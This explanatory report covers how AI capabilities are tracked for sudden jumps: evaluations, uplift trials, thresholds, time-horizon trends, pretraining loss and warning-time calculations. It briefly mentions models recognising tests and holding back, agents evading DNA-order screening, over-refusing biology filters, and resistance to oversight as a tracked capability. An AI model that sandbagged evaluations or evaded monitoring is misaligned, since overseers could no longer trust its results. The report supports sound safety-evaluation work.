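# Deciding which AI capabilities to monitor for sudden jumps

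## What does it mean to monitor an AI capability for a sudden jump?

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test new ones for a short list of dangerous abilities, and several governments run their own tests. Most of the lists include helping to make biological weapons and breaking into computer systems. When such an ability improves steadily, companies and governments have some time to prepare for the next step. A jump, or discontinuity, is an improvement much larger than the earlier trend predicted for the time elapsed. Discontinuity monitoring means measuring a capability against a stated trend, often enough to notice a jump and act on it. Nobody can monitor everything an AI system might learn to do, so someone has to decide in advance which capabilities to watch.

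### Capability dimensions

AI systems do not get better at everything together. A capability dimension is one kind of thing a system can do, such as finding flaws in software, that testers can measure separately from the rest. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, work through an example with two models made by their employer, Google. They took each model's score on a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and on a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1), and expressed it as a distance from the human average:

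z = (model's score − human average) ÷ standard deviation of human scores

In mathematics, the human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 (z = 1.99), which puts it in roughly the top 3% of a strong human field. On the visual reasoning puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% (z = −1.02). Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, reached z-scores of 2.29 in mathematics and 0.47 on the puzzles. Averaging the two scores would have hidden that visual reasoning improved by about 1.5 standard deviations in one model generation, while mathematics improved by only 0.3.

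Morris and colleagues conclude that anyone who tracks only general ability risks being surprised by a spike in one dimension. They still want general ability tracked, because they expect dangerous spikes to become more likely as it rises, and because a complicated harmful act, such as planning a biological attack, draws on several skills at once.

How finely to divide ability is a choice. Theories of human cognition use ten to twenty broad categories. A US government database of occupations lists 232 work activities, and a European one lists about 14,000 skills.

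### How evaluators test a capability

A capability evaluation is a structured test of one dimension of a model's ability. The easiest kind to run is a fixed set of questions with known answers, usually called a benchmark. Evaluators can give every new model the same benchmark and compare scores, so it is a natural way to track a trend. But developers can train towards any task specified precisely enough to grade (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*), so a high score may overstate the skill. A benchmark also stops being informative once most models score near the top. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, adds that models increasingly recognise when they are taking a test and behave differently.

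Agent tasks come closer to real use. The evaluator gives the model tools, such as a web browser and a command line, and a goal that takes many steps. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. A success like this shows what an agent can do under favourable conditions, but not how often it would succeed. Agent tests can also underestimate ability, because an agent with the necessary skill may fail on an incidental obstacle such as a CAPTCHA.

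In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and search for the worst a model can do. They can adapt to the model they are testing, unlike a fixed set of questions. The result depends heavily on who is on the team, how long they have and which tools they may use. Bengio and colleagues warn against treating a red team's failure to find a danger as evidence that the danger is small.

None of these methods directly measures whether a person could do more harm with the model than without it. That requires measuring uplift, which is how much more someone can do with an AI system than with the tools otherwise available. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) uses open documents, search engines and ordinary software as the baseline. A model that only repeats what a library book contains provides no uplift. Researchers measure uplift by giving the model to one group, withholding it from another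 and comparing the results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. All had internet access, and 77 could also use the leading language models with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, they tried to learn on their own the steps for producing a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core series of steps, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In cell culture, one of the steps, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. A pooled estimate made after the fact was that people with AI were about 1.4 times as successful on a typical task, with a range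 from slightly less successful to 2.6 times as successful.

The same generation of models was beating experts on written biology tests. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Testing whether people can write a protocol evidently measures something different from testing whether they can carry it out. The trial is also now old by the field's standards and provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

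### Thresholds and safety frameworks

To act on a test score, a company needs a capability threshold, which is a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which it must apply stronger safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare capability thresholds with two alternatives. One is a limit on the computing power used in training. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, developers have extra duties for models whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Computing power is easy to measure early, but it is a poor guide to danger. The other is a limit on risk itself, as in US aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues consider risk limits better in principle, but nobody can yet estimate risks from AI reliably enough to base decisions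 on them. They therefore recommend deciding how much risk is acceptable, working out which level of capability would exceed it, and using that level as the threshold for day-to-day decisions.

A company's safety framework is a published policy that names its tracked capabilities, which are those the company has committed to test for regularly, and sets a threshold and a response for each. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish such frameworks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes their structure as nested if-then commitments. A typical commitment is that if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use biological or chemical weapons, the developer will tighten its security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. Words like "meaningfully" are open to interpretation. In 2025, several developers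 could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, so they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

### Measuring, watching and responding

People use the word "monitoring" for at least three activities, and it is worth keeping them apart.

Measuring a capability gives a score for a particular date. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a careful measurement, but it cannot reveal a jump on its own because they ran it only once.

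Watching the trend means repeating comparable measurements and stating beforehand what rate of improvement to expect. The two Gemini models show why the second half of that matters. A gain of one and a half standard deviations in visual reasoning looks large, but two scores with no stated expectation cannot show whether it was a jump or the usual pace. (How to separate the two is a technical question in its own right.)

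Having a response ready means somebody has already decided what to do if the capability jumps, and has the authority and means to do it. Most safety frameworks describe restricting the model. Another response is to warn those who could be harmed. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, because agents might soon be able to flood the App Store with submissions. The stakes were small, but the case included a finding, someone who needed to know about it, and time to act, which are what a useful warning requires.

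Full monitoring requires all three activities, but often only one or two are present. The evaluation organisation METR publishes a widely cited graph of how long a task AI agents can complete. This is a good example of trend-watching, but publishing it doesn't commit anyone to act if the line bends upward. A safety framework can commit a company to respond but require tests too rarely to give warning. If a company tests only when a model is ready for release, it may find that the model is already past the threshold. Its warning time, the time between noticing that a threshold is near and a model crossing it, is then zero. Bengio and colleagues found that frameworks differ in how often they require tests and how large a margin they leave between the tested level and the threshold. A margin chosen for steady progress may be too small if a capability jumps.

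### Why somebody has to choose

It would make sense to monitor every capability if evaluations took few resources and did no harm. But some are demanding. The trial by Hong and colleagues ran for 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and took roughly 18,000 to 24,000 hours of participants' time, all to test one group of skills with one generation of models. The paper appeared about six months after the last session. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, no single uplift study can answer every question about a given threat. Red-teaming is also hard to repeat often, a point that *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) credits to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

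Models outgrow their tests, and only people with years of practice in a field can write harder ones. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), evaluation is therefore a recurring expense that rises as models improve, and offering more money hardly increases the supply of suitable experts. Running the tests also costs money. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reported that a single run of one popular programming benchmark cost thousands of dollars for some models, and that newer agent tests were becoming prohibitively expensive.

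Question sets are cheap enough that a company could run hundreds of them, so cost does not prevent it from lightly testing a long list of capabilities. But these cheap tests also provide the least evidence about what a person could do with an AI's help in a laboratory or on a real network. Someone still has to decide which capabilities warrant the expensive tests.

Listing a capability also affects people who mean no harm, because almost everything on the lists is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both benefit and serious harm. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, note that a looser definition would include kitchen knives, and suggest reserving the term for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. Even under the narrower definition, a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask a model the same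 question.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current safeguards tell such people apart. It tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 ordinary tasks adapted from published biology and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard, for example in an attached protein sequence. The systems refused between 7% and 74% of the ordinary tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all of them refused ordinary tasks more often. Most refusals came from filters that act before the model reasons about the request. The pattern suggests that these filters react to words such as "pathogen" and miss hazards in the data. A cautious developer might reasonably refuse some of the ordinary tasks, which were not risk-free, and the two firms behind the benchmark work in biotechnology and have an interest in fewer refusals. Even so, it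 is hard to defend a filter that stops legitimate work more often than concealed hazards.

### Two ways to get the list wrong

Whoever draws up a list can leave out something that matters or put on something that does not.

Omitting a capability from the list mostly harms outsiders who had no say in what it included, such as a hospital whose network fails or the people an outbreak reaches. An unlisted capability may never be tested, and without earlier scores nobody can show that it has jumped. Bengio and colleagues observe that existing frameworks concentrate on some risks and give less emphasis to others, including unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent. Those harms may not belong on a list meant for sudden strategic shifts, but whoever leaves them off should have to explain why.

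An unnecessary entry on the monitoring list burdens legitimate users first. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it chose to release quickly "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", and diverted most questions about biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The average burden was light, since the company's safeguards of every kind triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but for a working biologist the diversions affected most of the job. In August the company narrowed the filters, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported about 85% fewer diversions in Anthropic's own testing. Biology surely belonged on the list, but if a company attached safeguards this broad to a capability that didn't, users would bear a similar burden for no benefit.

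The second error also harms the developer through delays and lost business. It harms everyone who depends on the tests too, because experts who spend a month on a pointless entry can't spend it on a neglected one, which makes the first error more likely.

The two errors also differ in how easily anyone notices them. A refused request annoys an identifiable customer the same day, while an omission may go unnoticed until harm occurs, so complaints will tend to shorten lists more than lengthen them. However, Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act before the evidence is available can entrench measures that do not work. Separating monitoring from the response can ease this tension, because the burden on users comes almost entirely from the response. A company can test a capability and publish its trend for years without blocking any questions. Such an entry takes only the testers'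 time.

### Why compare AI with biosecurity?

Biosecurity, the effort to prevent the deliberate use of biology to cause harm, faced this problem before AI did. Its regulators also had to decide in advance which parts of a mostly beneficial science to watch, with incomplete evidence and with researchers who would be harmed by mistakes. Three decades of public debate provide a record of how those choices turned out. Grinbaum and Adomaitis propose applying biology's categories to language models, and they restate seven kinds of worrying experiment in terms of AI. The translation is strained in places, largely because biosecurity rules have mostly listed organisms and experiments, whereas AI lists consist of abilities. An inspector can check whether a laboratory's freezer holds a listed virus, but evaluators have to infer a listed ability from a model's performance, and the result depends on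 which tests they ran and how hard they tried.

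## How can a jump be told from ordinary fast progress?

Whether a steep rise in a score is a jump depends on how fast the score was rising before and on whether equal gains in the score reflect equal gains in ability. Researchers can usually estimate the earlier pace, but nobody has found a scale that measures ability in equal steps.

### Counting a jump in years of past progress

AI Impacts is a research group that looks to the history of technology for clues about AI. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* expresses the size of a jump as the years of earlier progress it represents:

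size of jump in years = (new value − value the earlier trend predicted) ÷ earlier progress per year

In an example from AI Impacts, the best chess programs improved as much in 2007 as they would have in a bit over five years at the previous pace. The group admits that deciding what the earlier trend was takes judgement.

AI Impacts counted a jump as large if it equalled at least ten years of progress, and found such jumps rare, with about five verified at the time of writing. It excluded the first appearance of something new, because any step up from zero counts as infinitely many years of progress. Its later survey, *Discontinuous progress investigation*, added a cut-off of a hundred years and found ten events above it, including the first nuclear weapons, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. AI Impacts had picked many of the trends because it suspected a jump, so the counts overstate how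 common jumps are in technology generally.

The same method works for AI. METR rates models by their time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers time people on tasks that last from seconds to many hours, estimate how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which that chance is 50%.

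*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released about 76 days later. That increase is 1.26 doublings. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the historical doubling time at about 210 days, so at that rate the increase would have taken about 265 days (1.26 × 210). The jump is the difference between 265 and 76 days, roughly half a year. But Greenblatt also gives a faster doubling time of 135 days for 2025 alone, which reduces the jump to about three months.

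The measurement was also uncertain, partly because METR had few tasks long enough to test Opus 4.6. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could have been anywhere from behind the long-run trend to almost two years ahead of it.

None of these figures is close to the ten-year cut-off, but that cut-off suits technologies that change slowly. At 210 days per doubling, ten years is about 17 doublings, which would take a model from five-hour tasks to tasks that require about four centuries of full-time work. Much smaller jumps could matter, so a cut-off for monitoring should depend on how long the response takes. If a company needs six months to prepare its safeguards, for example, a model that arrives six months ahead of trend leaves it with no warning time.

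### Sudden scores from steady improvement

Some apparent jumps come from how tasks are scored. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small language models did no better than chance while large ones did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

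Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that all-or-nothing scoring creates much of the sharp rise in scores. Under such scoring, a sum with one wrong digit gets zero, the same as a sum with every digit wrong. When they gave partial credit for the same kind of answer, the rise became smooth.

If a model must get all 50 steps of a task right, and it gets each step right independently with probability p, its chance of completing the task is p^50.

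| Success at each step | Success over all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 98% | 36.4% |
| 99% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% |

If a task has 50 independent steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate per step from 0.90 to 0.99 raises success on the whole task more than a hundredfold. An evaluator who ran the weaker model 20 times would have about a 90% chance of seeing only failures. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern, in that far more people managed cell culture than completed the core series of steps. This calculation simplifies how real agents perform, since they can notice a mistake and try again, and some steps are much harder than others.

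Later work suggests that the way tasks are scored does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on certain tasks, models performed at chance until their general skill at predicting text reached a particular level. This held even when the researchers used smoother scoring.

Danger can rise suddenly even when partial-credit scores rise gradually. Someone trying to recover a virus gains little from getting 49 of 50 steps right, so the all-or-nothing score is the better guide to harm. The score for each step gives earlier warning, so evaluators need to report both to show that a dangerous capability is approaching and when it has been reached.

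### No agreed scale of ability

Even when evaluators agree on the tasks and the marking, they have no scale on which a step of a given size always means the same amount of ability. Opus 4.6, for example, was either the largest advance ever made or a fairly modest one, depending on the unit. Its time horizon was seven hours longer than its predecessor's, a bigger gain than AI had made in its entire history up to then. That is 1.26 doublings, and since each doubling goes with roughly six percentage points more of METR's tasks solved, the gain in tasks solved was only seven or eight points.

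Some doublings of an AI's time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, the difficulty for AI hardly changes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's time horizon would appear to jump as the model improved through the easier range.

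METR's trend is more reliable than its individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual differences between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A company that set a threshold at a 40-hour horizon could therefore misjudge when models cross it by more than one doubling, even if its estimate of the pace was about right.

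Ratings like those used in chess measure ability by wins instead of hours or points scored. A player rated 200 higher than an opponent has an expected score of about 76%, whatever their two ratings are. This works well for games, but designing a pathogen involves no opponent, and nobody knows how to convert odds of winning into the ability to design one.

Composite indices merge many benchmarks into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together:

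expected score = σ(α × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The size of a step on the index depends on the curve Epoch assumes and on which benchmarks people write. Since 2024, they have written many on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where the newest models are strongest.

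The way evaluators run a test can change the result as much as the scale does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Comparing that score with Astra's 100% would put Astra ahead, although Fable scored higher when both models used the standard setup.

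Either score is a very large rise in eight months, but the years-of-progress method can't be used to measure its size, because a score near zero leaves no earlier trend to extend. AI Impacts argues that an important advance should also show up in some broader measure with a longer history. An evaluator would have to look for the jump there.

### Did progress speed up in 2026?

Time horizons suggest that progress sped up, though without a break at any one date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the horizon was doubling about every 110 days. Greenblatt's figures for earlier periods were 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The horizon's yearly growth has risen from a little over threefold to about tenfold.

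METR also had to change its tasks. Most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, so it needed longer ones, according to its February progress report (METR, 2026). On the new tasks, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours in November. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier reading for Opus 4.6. If the horizon was 12 hours in February and then doubled every 3.6 months, it should have passed 70 hours by November. The February reading may have been too high, or the new tasks may be harder for AI than old ones of the same length.

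Cotra's forecasts show how easily a single measurement can mislead. In January, the median guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. In March, after Opus 4.6, it seemed much too conservative. The November figure is again close to the January guess, although it comes from different tasks.

The acceleration is also uneven, with the fastest progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

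Epoch AI tested for a change of pace more formally. It fitted different curves to past results, such as a straight line and a curve that steepens, and checked which better predicted data it had held back. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which seemed to come from reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer). The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three measures rely heavily on newer reasoning tasks, which would make progress appear to speed up when reasoning models arrived.

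The blogger nostalgebraist splits the results by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) and finds that progress on the ECI sped up about twofold at OpenAI in 2024 and by a similar factor at Anthropic in late 2025. On this reading, the same advance in training reached the two companies at different times, and the industry as a whole did not accelerate twice. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on the company's internal index has accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, and thinks AI probably drove much of this but has no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The cause matters because Anthropic treats a doubled pace of progress as a threshold if AI is plausibly responsible, as Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

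The sharpest change of the year is in pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it does so:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next)

A lower loss is better. Perplexity, often used interchangeably with loss, is the same quantity on another scale. On 22 November, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

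However, the slow earlier trend consisted of one early drop followed by a long flat stretch. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4, released a few months later, at about 0.91. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 almost three years later.

The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the flat stretch explains the acceleration. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the research accumulated in that time produced its gains all at once in early 2026. The fast pace would then fade as the backlog ran out, whereas it may continue if AI systems are speeding up the research. Thirteen models from one company are too few to show which explanation is right. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that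 the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample is small.

### Perplexity as a general yardstick

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures to support a proposal that AI companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they have become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss also covers everything a model has learned from text, so nobody has to guess beforehand which ability will matter.

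Pachocki says that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. A company would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the 2026 rate, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate. Even if every company accepted a limit, the time left to prepare would depend heavily on which trend continued.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's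 internal index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a loss limit would have stopped it first, even though o3 was more capable, scoring 149 to GPT-4.5's 137.

Kaplan also argues that a company could easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. Besides loss, Kaplan would track three things: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Both scientists work for companies that any limit would apply to, but the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 is strong evidence regardless of who presents it.

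Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that tracking only perplexity, a measure derived from loss, would miss about half the progress in open models. The analysis covered 19 reasoning models whose developers had published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Among models with equal perplexity, later ones gained 6.9 ECI points a year, about 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models were improving. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models. Perplexity on ordinary web text gave much the same result, which weakens one criticism of OpenAI's figures, that measuring on code flatters recent models.

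Comparing companies is harder because each measures loss on its own data in its own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). Similarly, Patel and Han rejected loss on a fixed dataset for their experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) because they were comparing models trained on different data.

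Loss and the composite indices also give different results for 2026. OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend, while the ECI and a similar index from METR did not. In a research note of 5 December 2026, METR tentatively explains this by suggesting that models differ in how well they use a long written answer. Loss measures one prediction at a time, so it cannot capture the gain from reasoning at length.

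Loss or a composite index can help evaluators decide when to test for a dangerous ability. If either starts to improve faster, a company has reason to bring forward its expensive tests in biology and cyber security, since dangerous spikes become more likely as general ability rises. But these measures don't show which ability will jump. Lorica notes that lower loss has accompanied advances in mathematics and cyber security, but nobody had worked out beforehand which loss would bring which ability, a point that Mowshowitz quotes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A flat curve doesn't rule out a jump either. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, loss hardly moved while OpenAI's models learned to reason, and a company could train a model intensively on one hazardous skill without affecting its pretraining loss.

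### Three events that look sudden

In a true jump, the ability itself improves much faster than before. Scores on individual steps and success on the whole task both rise above their earlier trends, and earlier models still fail when evaluators retest them with the same tools and effort. Because no gradual improvement gives warning of the jump, the only protection is to test often and keep a safety margin large enough for an unexpected gain.

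A smooth rise in capability can look like a jump when it crosses a threshold of harm. A model whose success rate per step goes from 95% to 99% will go from rarely finishing a 50-step task to usually finishing it, even if each step improved exactly as the trend predicted. The same can happen when a model gains the last of several skills that a task needs. AI Impacts doubts that this is often sudden in practice, because people can usually supply the missing skill themselves and so benefit from the tool earlier. This argument works well for a trained biologist with an AI assistant, but less well for a novice or an agent working alone. Evaluators who track the separate steps can see this kind of crossing coming, so they should be surprised only if they chose the wrong tests.

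In a late discovery, the model already had the ability and someone has only now found how to bring it out. GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost thirty points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted setup than with the standard one. A tester who switched from the standard setup to the adapted one from one month to the next would have recorded a large rise in a model that had not changed. A model that recognises a test and holds back would produce the same misleading record. Evaluators can check for late discovery by running the old model with the new method. Even so, the warning comes too late, since users may have had the ability for months and a company cannot recall weights it has already published.

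## Which sudden jumps would matter strategically?

A list of capabilities to monitor for sudden jumps should include those whose early arrival would make the outcome much worse, because defenders would have made good use of the lost time. Some jumps are harmless, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's enormous rise on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. Other capabilities are very dangerous but may arrive slowly enough for people to prepare.

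*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, describes one sudden danger and one slower one. Both come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. AGI might suddenly provide a "wonder weapon", such as the ability to break through an enemy's cyber defences in a single first strike. The written version from RAND, the research organisation where Mitre works, adds that the victim might be unable to retaliate in kind. AGI might also change what makes a military strong as armed forces adopt it at scale, for example by helping those who search for hidden forces more than those who hide them. That change could matter just as much, but adoption takes time and rivals could anticipate it.

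### Six tests

Sudden jumps in most capabilities would not cause enough harm to matter strategically. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) takes its minimum level of harm from two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. A jump that stays below that level isn't a strategic danger, even though it might ruin a business or annoy millions of people.

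The damage from a late response depends on whether the harm can be undone. A bank can refund stolen money, so responding two months late means two months of avoidable losses. But an epidemic that a model helped start would continue even after the developer withdrew the model.

How long a defence takes to build matters only relative to how much warning defenders get. If it takes two weeks, cutting the warning from a year to six months changes nothing. But some defences take decades. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. A century of progress would then take a decade, and the science would overtake America's new Columbia-class submarines before the last of the twelve was first deployed.

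Many capabilities help both attackers and defenders, so it matters who benefits first. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that one model may get better at finding software flaws while another gets better at repairing them, so attackers and defenders may not advance together. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), real-world obstacles matter as well as technical potential.

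Fast spread is bad if a capability lets individuals do great harm. Much of this spread has already happened in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an assessment of 57 leading AI tools for biology, which found that 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Slow spread is worse when a capability gives one state an advantage over another, because the lead lasts longer.

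The last test is whether a capability speeds up the development of others. A jump in such a capability deserves attention even if it harms nobody directly, because it shortens the warning time for everything else on the list.

OpenAI uses five criteria that partly overlap with these six tests. A capability that can't cause grave harm is excluded whatever its other results, so the tests don't add up to a score. Among the remaining capabilities, a jump adds the most danger when the harm is permanent and the defence takes longer to build than the warning time.

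### Working out the warning time

A worked example shows how little it can take to use up a safety margin. The numbers are illustrative.

Suppose a company needs six months to build safeguards and starts when a test shows a model within three doublings of a capability threshold. At 3.6 months per doubling, the pace METR reported in November 2026, the threshold is 10.8 months away when the model comes within range. But the company tests every three months, and a model may come within range the day after a test, so the company may not notice for up to three months.

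margin = (doublings to the threshold − doublings jumped) × doubling time − time to build safeguards − time between tests

Without a jump, the margin is 10.8 − 6 − 3 = 1.8 months. A jump of one doubling removes 3.6 months from that margin, so the safeguards arrive 1.8 months late.

| Case | Margin without a jump (months) | Margin after a one-doubling jump (months) |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 1.8 | −1.8 |
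| Tests every month | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Safeguards take three months | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Work starts four doublings below the threshold | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Each doubling takes 7 months | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| Each doubling takes 1.8 months | −3.6 | −5.4 |

The pace of progress matters most, and the company has the least control over it. At seven months per doubling, roughly the long-run pace, the safeguards would be ready with five months to spare despite the jump. If progress is twice as fast as METR's figure, they would be late even without a jump. The company can test more often, start earlier, or build safeguards in advance and leave them switched off, which costs money but doesn't burden users.

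In the original case, a jump of half a doubling uses up the whole margin. The possible error in METR's time horizons is larger than that, so the company could miss its deadline just by misjudging the model's time horizon.

The 3.6-month doubling time also comes largely from software tasks. Nobody has shown that skill in biology or persuasion doubles at that rate, or that it makes sense to measure either in doublings. And no testing schedule can give enough warning to build a defence that takes decades, such as a new fleet of submarines. Early warning in such cases is mainly useful for diplomacy.

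### Comparing the candidates

Six kinds of capability come up repeatedly in debates about strategic dangers. The entries below are rough judgements, and experts would dispute several of them.

| Capability | Worst plausible harm | Reversible? | Time defenders need | Does attack gain first? | Spread | Speeds up others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons help | Millions of deaths (biological) | No | Months to years | Probably | Fast for advice, slower for laboratory skill | Little |
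| Cyber offence | Many billions of dollars, some deaths | Mostly | Days to years | Often, unless defenders get access first | Fast | Somewhat, through theft of AI models |
| Automated AI research | Depends on what it produces | Partly | Unknown | Unclear | Slow at first | Strongly |
| Resistance to oversight | Loss of control over AI | Perhaps not | Unknown | Yes | With the model | No, but it can hide them |
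| Mass manipulation | Political upheaval or war | Slowly | Years | Unclear | Fast | Little |
| Locating hidden nuclear forces | Nuclear war or coercion | No | Decades | Yes, if it works | Slow | Little |

### Biological and chemical weapons

An AI system could help someone choose a pathogen, obtain the materials, make it and release it. The review by Chan and colleagues found that AI so far helps mainly with the digital parts of this work. In one study they cite, novices with a language model were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet. In another, every AI agent tested beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments and at evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. But the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI in completing the physical work.

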